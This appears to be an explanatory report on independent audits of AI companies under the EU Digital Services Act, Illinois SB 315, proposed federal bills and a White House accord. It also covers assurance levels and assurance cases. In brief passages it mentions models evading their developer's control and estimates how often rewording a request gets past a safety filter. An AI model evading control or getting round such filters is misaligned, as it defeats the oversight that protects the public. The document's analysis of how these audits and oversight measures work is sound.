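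The auditor will have to establish whether OpenAI complied with each of its duties under the Act during the audited period. This goes further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, because the duties come from a law and some of them concern results. But the audit still assesses legal compliance, so OpenAI could pass without anyone having shown that ChatGPT is safe.

### The search function or the whole chatbot?

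The designation is based on the number of people who use ChatGPT to search the web. OpenAI declared about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of this function for the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The Commission publishes such numbers without endorsing how companies calculate them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI has since reported 185.6 million users for the six months to September on its help page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

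It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the auditor must examine. The European Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts in several ways, including by searching the web. The search function is certainly covered, and the chat function, which often answers from the model alone, may be too. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that OpenAI must assess risks from its service and any "related systems", and that chat arguably counts as one. They add that a risk assessment could hardly ignore the model's training and design, since these also affect the search answers. However, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. OpenAI also used the narrower term "ChatGPT search"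 in its statement to the payments news site PYMNTS, reported in *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*.

In the helpline example, if a user in Lyon asks for a suicide helpline number, ChatGPT will probably search the web, and the reply falls within the designated function. If the same user writes late at night that life feels pointless, ChatGPT may reply without searching. OpenAI must assess risks to users' mental well-being, but whether the second conversation is in scope depends on the "related systems" question. Unless the Commission settles that question, the auditor will have to take a position, and readers of the report should look for it early.

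OpenAI's additional duties and the first audited period both begin four months after the Commission notified the company of the designation, around the end of December 2026. The auditor must complete the report within a year of that date, so by around the end of 2027. Under the Act, a company has up to three months after receiving the report to publish it, so the public may not see the first audit of ChatGPT until spring 2028.

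### Whose benchmarks?

Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 37 Independent audit*, requires the company to pay for an audit of its compliance with the duties in Chapter III and with any commitments it has made under the Act's codes of conduct and crisis protocols. Some of these duties are concrete. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026, for example, so it will have to keep a public repository of them. Other duties are very open-ended, such as Article 34's requirement that a company identify and assess the "systemic risks" of its service, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, elections or public health. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

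A separate regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), sets out the audit method. Before the auditor starts testing, the company must describe its internal controls for each duty, meaning the processes and tests it uses to monitor its own compliance. It must also supply its past measurements, explanations of the relevant algorithms and the benchmarks it uses to decide whether it complies. It must then give the auditor access to the necessary data, staff, premises and test environments.

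The auditor bases the audit criteria on the company's benchmarks, so OpenAI will partly set the standard it has to meet, as it could under ISO/IEC 42001. According to an explanatory passage in the regulation, if a company meets a benchmark that the auditor considers too low, the auditor should still give a positive conclusion and attach remarks on the benchmark.

For systemic risks, though, the regulation requires auditors to ask questions that a company can't answer by citing its benchmark. They must examine whether the company identified its risks appropriately, taking into account regional and linguistic differences, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. They must also compare how the company dealt with a risk before and after it introduced a safeguard. An auditor of ChatGPT could ask whether OpenAI checked its helpline answers in Hungarian as well as English,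 and how many answers went wrong before and after it changed a filter. An auditor who pursues these questions should be able to detect a weak benchmark.

For each duty, the auditor also sets a materiality threshold, in words or numbers, before starting work. The auditor might treat ten missing entries in a repository of a million advertisements as immaterial, but treat a helpline number that has been wrong for a month in one country as material, even if few people asked for it.

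All conclusions require reasonable rather than limited assurance.

### When the auditor has to test the algorithm

The regulation distinguishes two ways of gathering evidence. A "substantive analytical procedure" is an assessment of information, such as logs or records of decisions, to infer whether the company complies. A "test" is a measurement, experiment or other check, such as sending 2,000 messages to the chatbot and grading the replies.

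For every duty, auditors must both analyse information about the company's internal controls and test those controls. To decide whether the company actually complied, they must always analyse information, but they must run tests only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary. An auditor could therefore confirm that OpenAI's weekly check of helpline answers runs as described and read the results, without testing the answers directly.

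The introduction to the regulation goes further, saying that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests. It suggests adversarial tests, tests in simulated environments and independent reproduction of the company's accuracy figures. For chat functions based on large language models, it says the auditor should first judge the company's controls and then choose tests according to how robust those controls are. The introduction to an EU law guides how the law is read but imposes no duties of its own, so it leaves much to the auditor's judgement.

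Auditors who use samples choose them without interference from the company and must justify the sample size and method in their report. The samples should reflect changes to the service during the audit period and, where appropriate, groups such as minors. This will take some work for ChatGPT, because a sample of conversations from March may be weak evidence about a model that OpenAI introduced in September.

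### Audit risk, with numbers

How much checking is enough? The regulation makes auditors answer this separately for each duty by analysing "audit risk", the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. They must consider three components:

- **Inherent risk** is the risk of non-compliance that comes from the service, its use and context, or the duty itself. A chatbot that many teenagers confide in has a high inherent risk for duties about minors' well-being.
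- **Control risk** is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent, or to detect and correct in time, a misstatement. A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error in what the company gives the auditor, including in a test environment.
- **Detection risk** is the risk that the auditor misses a misstatement that matters.

Financial auditors have long combined the three in a formula:

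audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and estimates inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. The highest acceptable detection risk is then:

0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125

For example, if 80 of 100 similar audits would involve a serious error without the company's controls, and the controls catch half of these errors, 40 remain. For no more than 5 of the 100 audits to end with an undetected error, the auditor can miss at most 5 of those 40, or 12.5%.

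The auditor can estimate the first two risks but not change them, and so adjusts the amount of work to bring detection risk to the required level. If the company's controls were worse, with a control risk of 0.9, the auditor could accept missing only about 7% of the remaining errors and would need larger samples or better tests. With excellent controls and a control risk of 0.2, the auditor could accept missing 31%. A company that persuades its auditor that its controls are strong therefore gets a lighter examination. This saves unnecessary work if the auditor is right about the controls, but if not, the audit can miss more errors than the auditor intended to allow.

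The 5% is also easy to confuse with the chance that a clean conclusion is wrong, which can be higher. In the example, 60 audits have no remaining error and 5 have one that the auditor missed. If the auditor never raises a false alarm, 65 audits end with a clean conclusion, and 5 of those conclusions, or nearly 8%, are wrong.

The European Commission's regulation requires auditors to consider the three risks and reduce them enough for reasonable assurance, but it gives no formula for combining them and no target such as 5%. Its definitions would not fit the financial formula, which multiplies the risks, very well. The regulation defines inherent risk in terms of non-compliance, but control and detection risk in terms of misstatements. Its definition of audit risk also includes wrongly failing a company that complied, which the financial formula leaves out.

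The numbers in the formula would be rough, because nobody has a hundred comparable chatbots from which to estimate an inherent risk of 0.8. It seems sensible to use the formula to think about where to test harder. But an auditor who reported an audit risk of exactly 5% for "effective mitigation of risks to mental health" would be claiming far too much.

### One negative conclusion is enough

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty. It is "positive" if the company complied and "negative" if it did not. "Positive with comments" means the company complied but the auditor has remarks on the company's benchmarks or recommends improvements that would not change the conclusion. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, the report must explain why.

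The worst conclusion on any legal duty then determines the overall opinion. The opinion is negative if any conclusion is negative, positive with comments if at least one is positive with comments and none is negative, and positive if all are positive. OpenAI could handle every risk to children well and still get a negative opinion because its advertisement repository lacked a required field. Readers who want to know about the helpline need the conclusions on Articles 34 and 35, since they would learn almost nothing about it from the overall opinion.

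If the audit report contains recommendations, the company must publish an implementation report describing what it will do about them. It may decline a recommendation if it gives reasons.

### What did the first two rounds find?

Auditors examined 19 services in the first round, which ended in 2024. Every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The authors work at KPMG, which carries out some of these audits. Their firm compared the two rounds in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026):

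| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services compared | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions on single duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

Negative conclusions nearly halved, but the share of services with a negative overall opinion barely changed, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. In the second round, only Stripchat, a pornography site, got a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat got a positive opinion with comments.

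Gjorgjiev and colleagues read the change as a measurable improvement in compliance, which is plausible for some duties. Negative conclusions on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees, fell to zero from between 13% and 25%. But the trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The three percentages for each duty add up to 100, so they seem to leave out cases in which auditors reached no conclusion. A company's figures would then improve if its auditor withheld a conclusion that had been negative the year before. The second round also included four services that were not in the first.

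Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. Part of this increase may come from how KPMG counted conclusions. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion per article of the Act, and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article, so a single failure could count several times.

The auditors reached negative conclusions most often on concrete duties. One such duty is to notify people promptly of decisions about content they reported and tell them how to appeal. In the second round, 43% of the conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15%. On the duty to identify and assess systemic risks, only 5% were negative, but 45% came with comments and auditors reached no conclusion for another 18%. KPMG attributes the many comments to the broad and subjective interpretation of the articles on systemic risk, and asks for more guidance. An audit of ChatGPT would probably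 find a late notification, but it is much less certain to find a badly assessed risk to mental health.

Companies began publishing the third round of reports in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library that lets an AI assistant retrieve passages from the reports so that they are easier to compare.

### How auditors examined the platforms' algorithms

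*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, January 2026) compares the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It examines how different auditors checked the same rules in three areas: the transparency of recommender systems and the choices users have over them, the ban on profiling minors for advertising, and the ban on targeting advertisements with sensitive personal data.

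They found that methods and outcomes differed considerably between auditors, and that the audits lacked technical depth where AI was involved. The auditors had followed ISAE 3000. Its techniques work well for a ledger or an approval process, which will probably behave the same tomorrow as today, but less well for a recommender system, whose behavior changes with each user and each update.

Solarova and colleagues also describe how auditors can check a company's description of its algorithm against that same description. They cite earlier research on TikTok. TikTok shows users a reason for each recommended video, and for accounts that had never commented on anything, 34% of the recommended videos were labelled "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only confirmed that every video had a clear explanation would have found nothing wrong.

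One proposed remedy is "algorithmic auditing", in which auditors simulate users and record how the system responds. For ChatGPT, an auditor could set up accounts for fictional 15-year-olds and adults, hold the same conversations from each account over several weeks, and compare how often a helpline number appears. This could reveal, for instance, that the chatbot gives the number on the first day but stops once it has stored memories of earlier chats, which an auditor would be unlikely to learn from reviewing OpenAI's written controls.

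The study covers only four services in the first round of audits and relies on public reports, which may omit tests that the auditors performed. According to KPMG, by the second round no auditor relied on controls alone to assess a recommender system. That answers part of the criticism, but "substantive" work can still consist of analysing the company's own records. KPMG also found that reports described the auditors' methods inconsistently, so outsiders often can't tell whether anyone experimented with the algorithm.

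### Systemic risk on paper, and the case of X

The sharpest criticism concerns systemic risk. John Albert of the University of Amsterdam's DSA Observatory reviewed all 19 first-round reports. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, he concludes that auditors mostly checked procedure on this subject. They looked at whether a company had a documented process, linked each risk to a safeguard and produced paperwork that matched the formal requirements.

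One of his examples, especially relevant to AI companies, is the Act's requirement that a company do a new risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks. In at least three audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do such an assessment, but didn't identify any particular feature that should have had one. OpenAI changes its models and features often, so it will repeatedly have to decide which changes need an assessment. For its auditor, checking those decisions matters more than checking whether OpenAI has a policy.

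FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected its risks. X said that a separate assessment of data risks existed but never provided it. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X had treated this only as a safeguard, although leaving the posts up could also create risk.

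X declined to follow these recommendations, arguing that the Commission was already investigating it, that the duties were unclear and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired another firm, BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating. Albert asks whether a company can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. The change does not prove that X chose BDO for this reason. The Act lets companies change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require regular changes to protect independence.

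BDO also followed industry guidance. The European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms, advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating the same duty. Auditors had done so for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round. Auditors say they do this because the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

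The stated reason is partly right, because reasonable assurance requires sufficient evidence. But auditors have broad rights of access to the company's data and staff, and can base a conclusion on the evidence they gather. An open investigation seems to be a reason to test more, since the delegated regulation treats outside indications of risk as grounds for doubt, and doubt as grounds for more testing. If the Commission began investigating how ChatGPT affects users' mental health, an auditor who followed the industry guidance might stay silent on that subject.

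Audit firms have not applied the practice consistently. According to KPMG, X received no negative conclusion on any duty in the second round, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. X's result is hard to reconcile with the regulation, under which an overall opinion is negative only if at least one conclusion is negative.

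The auditors can fairly reply that they were not lenient, since they gave negative conclusions to 18 of the 19 companies or services that were paying them in the first round. They can also reply that nobody had settled what a good assessment of systemic risk looks like. This may slowly change, as the Commission published non-binding guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. Gjorgjiev and colleagues expect these to influence the third round of audits and note that companies could adopt them as benchmarks, but leave open how far they will be applied. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that very rigid standards could fail to suit different platforms or keep up with changing algorithms.

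The Commission can itself penalise a poor risk assessment, so the Act does not leave the final judgement to auditors. The Commission describes audits as one source of information among several. PPC Land reports that in May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products, two years after designating it. On a similar timetable, a decision about ChatGPT would come in the second half of 2028, months after the first audit report.

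## What must auditors of frontier AI developers establish?

From 2028, the Illinois law SB 315 will require the largest AI developers to have a yearly independent audit. The auditor must establish whether the developer published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and followed it, but not whether the plan is good enough. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, although the published commitments don't settle what that auditor must establish.

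### Who is covered in Illinois?

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York had passed a similar requirement, but lawmakers removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it.

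The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the definition, whichever is later. The final "enrolled" text has the same wording on audits as the earlier "engrossed" version.

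The Act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot's failure to give a suicide helpline number falls outside this definition. An Illinois auditor could therefore ignore risks to users' mental well-being, which the EU's auditor of ChatGPT must consider.

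The Act requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from using its models internally. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of these topics.

The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the framework duty. Under that section, developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duties to report incidents to the state within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them, although the framework must describe how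 the developer handles incidents.

### What the auditor sees and what the public gets

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It can impose security rules, such as restricting notes or requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

"Materials" clearly covers documents and test records, but the Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the model itself. The EU's rules explicitly give auditors access to data, staff, premises and test environments. This difference could matter a lot. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million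 documents can get no more done than one with none.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor must describe the methods and the information reviewed, name the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest and sign the results. The Act doesn't specify a level of assurance, whereas the EU requires reasonable assurance for every conclusion. Readers of an Illinois report may therefore have to judge from the auditor's methods how much confidence the report supports.

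Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report itself, the developer can make the same redactions, so they may not see all of it.

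Disputes over redaction seem likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and publish their findings. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact sensitive material but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that such redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

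The Act sets no deadline for the auditor's report, so the first one might not appear until well after January 2028. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer over the audit or the framework. A developer can be fined for failing to have the audit done or for breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, and $3 million for each later one.

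### A developer can follow a bad plan perfectly

Suppose a developer's framework contains this commitment: "Before release, we test whether a model can give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. If it can, we add a filter, and we release the model only if the filter blocks at least 95% of dangerous requests in our tests."

An auditor can verify all of this. If the records show that the developer ran the test in March, found that the model could help, added a filter that blocked 96% of dangerous requests, and released the model in May, then the developer complied.

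But is 95% enough? With a filter that blocks 96% of requests, each attempt has a 4% chance of getting through. If someone rewords a request 20 times, and each attempt has an independent chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%

Real attempts are not independent. The developer might ban the user after the third try, or the attacker might learn from each refusal and do better than 56%. Either way, an auditor who confirms that the developer complies with its 95% rule learns very little about whether the rule keeps the risk acceptably low. The auditor could make a recommendation about the threshold, but the Act doesn't require a judgement on it. A developer that found 95% inconvenient could lower it to 90% and publish the change with a justification within 30 days. The next auditor would then check compliance with the 90% rule.

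The Act requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy" of its safeguards before releasing a model. The developer does this review itself, and an auditor can confirm that it took place without agreeing with its conclusions.

Because the Act penalises developers for breaking their frameworks, they also have a reason to promise less. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes an existing commitment that begins "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer can comply with this without consulting anyone. The center wants developers to write concrete commitments and other states to set substantive standards for what counts as an adequate framework.

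The ban on misleading statements probably comes closest to making an auditor examine the risk itself. If a developer announced that its model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, the auditor would have reason to compare that claim with the internal test results. But a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time doesn't break the rule, and a developer can avoid this kind of check by saying little.

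Lawmakers had an understandable reason to have auditors check only compliance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still notoriously hard, and that people disagree about which risks are most important. A fixed 95% in the law might have been no better than the developer's own figure. The Act could instead have required the developer to argue for its figure in an assurance case and the auditor to examine the argument.

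### Can anyone do these audits yet?

Under the Act, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use almost the same wording for their rules on auditing financial statements, but the Act doesn't define the phrase for AI.

NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told Illinois lawmakers in May that no such standards exist for frontier model safety. It said there were also no certified auditors or established methods, and that the bill created no process for developing them. It argued that developers would therefore face fines unless they found "non-existent auditors" to apply unwritten standards. NetChoice asked lawmakers to remove the audit duty, or at least to commission a study first on whether such audits were feasible.

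Some of NetChoice's testimony doesn't apply to the law that passed. The group objected to a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", asking whether a 0.1% chance would be reasonable, but neither the engrossed nor the enrolled text contains that ban. Its complaint that "meaningful human oversight" is undefined still applies, because the phrase remains in the definition of catastrophic risk.

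The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the 2028 start gives developers, regulators and auditors enough time to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop methods. It adds that checking a developer against its own framework is a relatively modest task.

This last point is the best answer to NetChoice. Auditors already check whether companies follow their own procedures under ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, and ISAE 3000 provides general rules for such engagements. An Illinois auditor would need staff who understand frontier models, but would not need new methods for measuring catastrophic risk. NetChoice would have a much stronger case against a law that required auditors to judge whether a developer's procedures are adequate.

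The delay won't produce a standard by itself, and the Act doesn't assign anyone to write one. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has published initial best practices, and there is now also an AI Evaluator Forum, according to Brundage and colleagues. But in September 2026, Krywko reported that there was still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. The NYU center suggests that the state's emergency management agency could publish non-binding guidance. Without such guidance, two auditors could examine the same developer at very different depths and both claim to follow best practice.

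### What would the federal bills change?

Congress could replace the Illinois audit with a national one. Under a June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act, the director of CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large developers would need two audits a year, and the verifiers would get a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The draft would override state laws for three years.

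Commentators describe the verifiers' job differently. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), they would audit compliance with the draft's transparency duties. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, which campaigns for this kind of verification, describes an "independent crash-test of the product", in which verifiers use their own tools to check that a model doesn't pose a threat of catastrophic harm. If Fathom's reading is right, the draft would require much more than Illinois does, because verifiers would have to judge the danger themselves.

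In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan followed with the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would set uniform national standards for independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

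Small differences in definitions would change what an auditor looks for. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, treats any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. In Illinois, such access counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so stealing the weights would not by itself be a reportable incident.

Illinois's agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute, but only if the substitute requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. A developer that meets the federal requirements would then also comply with the Illinois Act.

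### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists internal controls and board oversight. The six companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

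The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House then published. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

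The published commitment to hire an external auditor leaves most of the audit undefined. It doesn't specify whether the audit covers one model or the whole company, which criteria apply, what the auditor may see, what level of assurance the audit should give, or whether anyone outside the company will read the conclusion. It is also voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company could meet it by paying a firm to test its newest chatbot for two weeks or by giving an auditor a year with its safety team.

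The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so each company may again write its own criteria. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times. The board could in principle set common criteria.

### Four ways a correct finding can mislead

Even with good criteria, an auditor can be right about what they examined and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes "abstraction errors" and describe four of them.

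"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. For example, an auditor might find that a company's public chatbot handles talk of suicide well, but miss that the company also supplies a homework app with a customised version that lacks the helpline filter.

"Configuration drift" happens when an auditor's results no longer match the product because the company has changed the settings around the model. Suppose a filter scores every message from 0 to 1 for signs of suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot adds a helpline number if the score is above 0.5. In March, an auditor sends 1,000 realistic messages and gets the helpline number in 970 replies. In April, users complain that it appears when they write "this homework is killing me", so engineers raise the threshold to 0.8. The same 1,000 messages would now produce the helpline number only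 820 times, although the model and its name in the app are unchanged. The audit report would still be accurate about March, but it would mislead a parent who read it in May. The same error can occur on the day of the audit if the company gives the auditor a test copy whose settings differ from those of the live product.

Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, which Brundage and colleagues call "non-compositional safety and security". A helpline filter might work well on English messages, and a translation tool might translate Hungarian accurately. But if the company puts the translation after the filter, Hungarian messages reach the model without being properly screened. An auditor who tested the filter and the translation tool separately would pass both.

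The last error, "boundary mismatch", concerns security. The public service might have strict login requirements and usage limits, while the company stores its model weights or research code much less securely. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies.

The Illinois Act helps with some of these errors because it requires frameworks to cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights. But a yearly audit can easily miss configuration drift, because a company may change its settings every week. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor settings and behaviour automatically. They also want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.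 In the example, the March result would have expired as soon as the engineers changed the threshold.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how many of these errors an audit can rule out. At the lower levels, auditors accept more of the company's claims without checking them. The dates in the table are the paper's estimates from January 2026.

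| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Can reveal | Can miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and some internal information | Tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red teaming, document review | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in safeguards | Hidden capabilities, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Already |
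| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems, safety cases, decision records, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red teaming, comparing practice with policy | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant staff | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment and undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
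| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including short-notice inspections of buildings | Several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks | Deliberate deception, even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed significant new investment. The paper described AAL-4 as infeasible at the time and compared it to verifying an arms-control treaty. It very loosely estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

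AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors must confirm that the system they tested is the one the public uses. One method is to develop a statistical signature from the model's behaviour. A signature of the model alone wouldn't detect the changed helpline threshold, because the model stayed the same, so the auditor would also need to check the filter's settings.

A higher assurance level makes the auditor's conclusion more reliable, but it doesn't make the criteria stricter. In the paper's example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditor repeated the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. If that procedure is weak, a higher level only gives readers more confidence that the company followed it.

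The paper's authors have a stake in the subject. Miles Brundage, the lead author, founded AVERI, a non-profit that advocates outside audits of AI companies, as reported in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Some of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models or sell certification. But the paper acknowledges that AAL-1 engagements, the kind of work these organisations already do, would not qualify as audits under some standards in other fields, and that their conclusions have a "short half-life".

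The Illinois audit doesn't correspond exactly to any level on this scale. It goes beyond AAL-1, which focuses on one system, by examining controls across the company. But the Act doesn't explicitly require the auditor to test a model, which even AAL-1 includes. The White House accord doesn't set a level.

When the paper appeared, a few engagements had reached AAL-1, including a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports by the evaluation group METR. The period in which the authors expected AAL-2 to become feasible has passed. As of early December 2026, no auditor appears to have published an audit described as AAL-2, although some assessments may meet some of its requirements without using the label.

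## How is an assurance case built, and how can it mislead?

An Illinois auditor can confirm that a developer met its own 95% threshold even if nobody has explained why 95% is enough. In an assurance case, the developer has to give that explanation and attach the evidence, so that critics can challenge any step. If nobody challenges it, the case can make a dangerous system look safe. A British military aircraft that caught fire in 2006 had a completed safety case, but it left unresolved the hazard that killed everyone on board.

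### From Toulmin to an international standard

The structure of an assurance case owes a lot to the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described in 1958 how people justify claims in everyday argument. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a hospital pump's alarm detects excess flow, because it did so in 600 bench tests. Toulmin would call the test results the data. The step from data to claim depends on a general rule, which he called the warrant. Here the warrant is that a pump that works on a bench will also work on a ward. The warrant may need support of its own, called backing. A qualifier such as "almost certainly" gives the strength of the claim, and a rebuttal lists exceptions, such as drugs much thicker than the test fluid. People often leave the warrant unstated, so it is a good place to look for weaknesses.

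In the 1970s, a British government committee concluded that detailed safety rules had not made workplaces safe. Graydon and Holloway (2016) explain in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that the rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain therefore began requiring operators to assess their own risks, choose their own controls and justify them in a written argument called a safety case. From the start, operators also had to commission independent audits of their safety management.

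The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, dates from 2011 and has a 2022 edition. It requires a top-level claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, and lets the author choose the notation. Because it specifies which parts a case must have but not how good they must be, an auditor could confirm that a case conforms and still find its argument unconvincing.

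### Two notations

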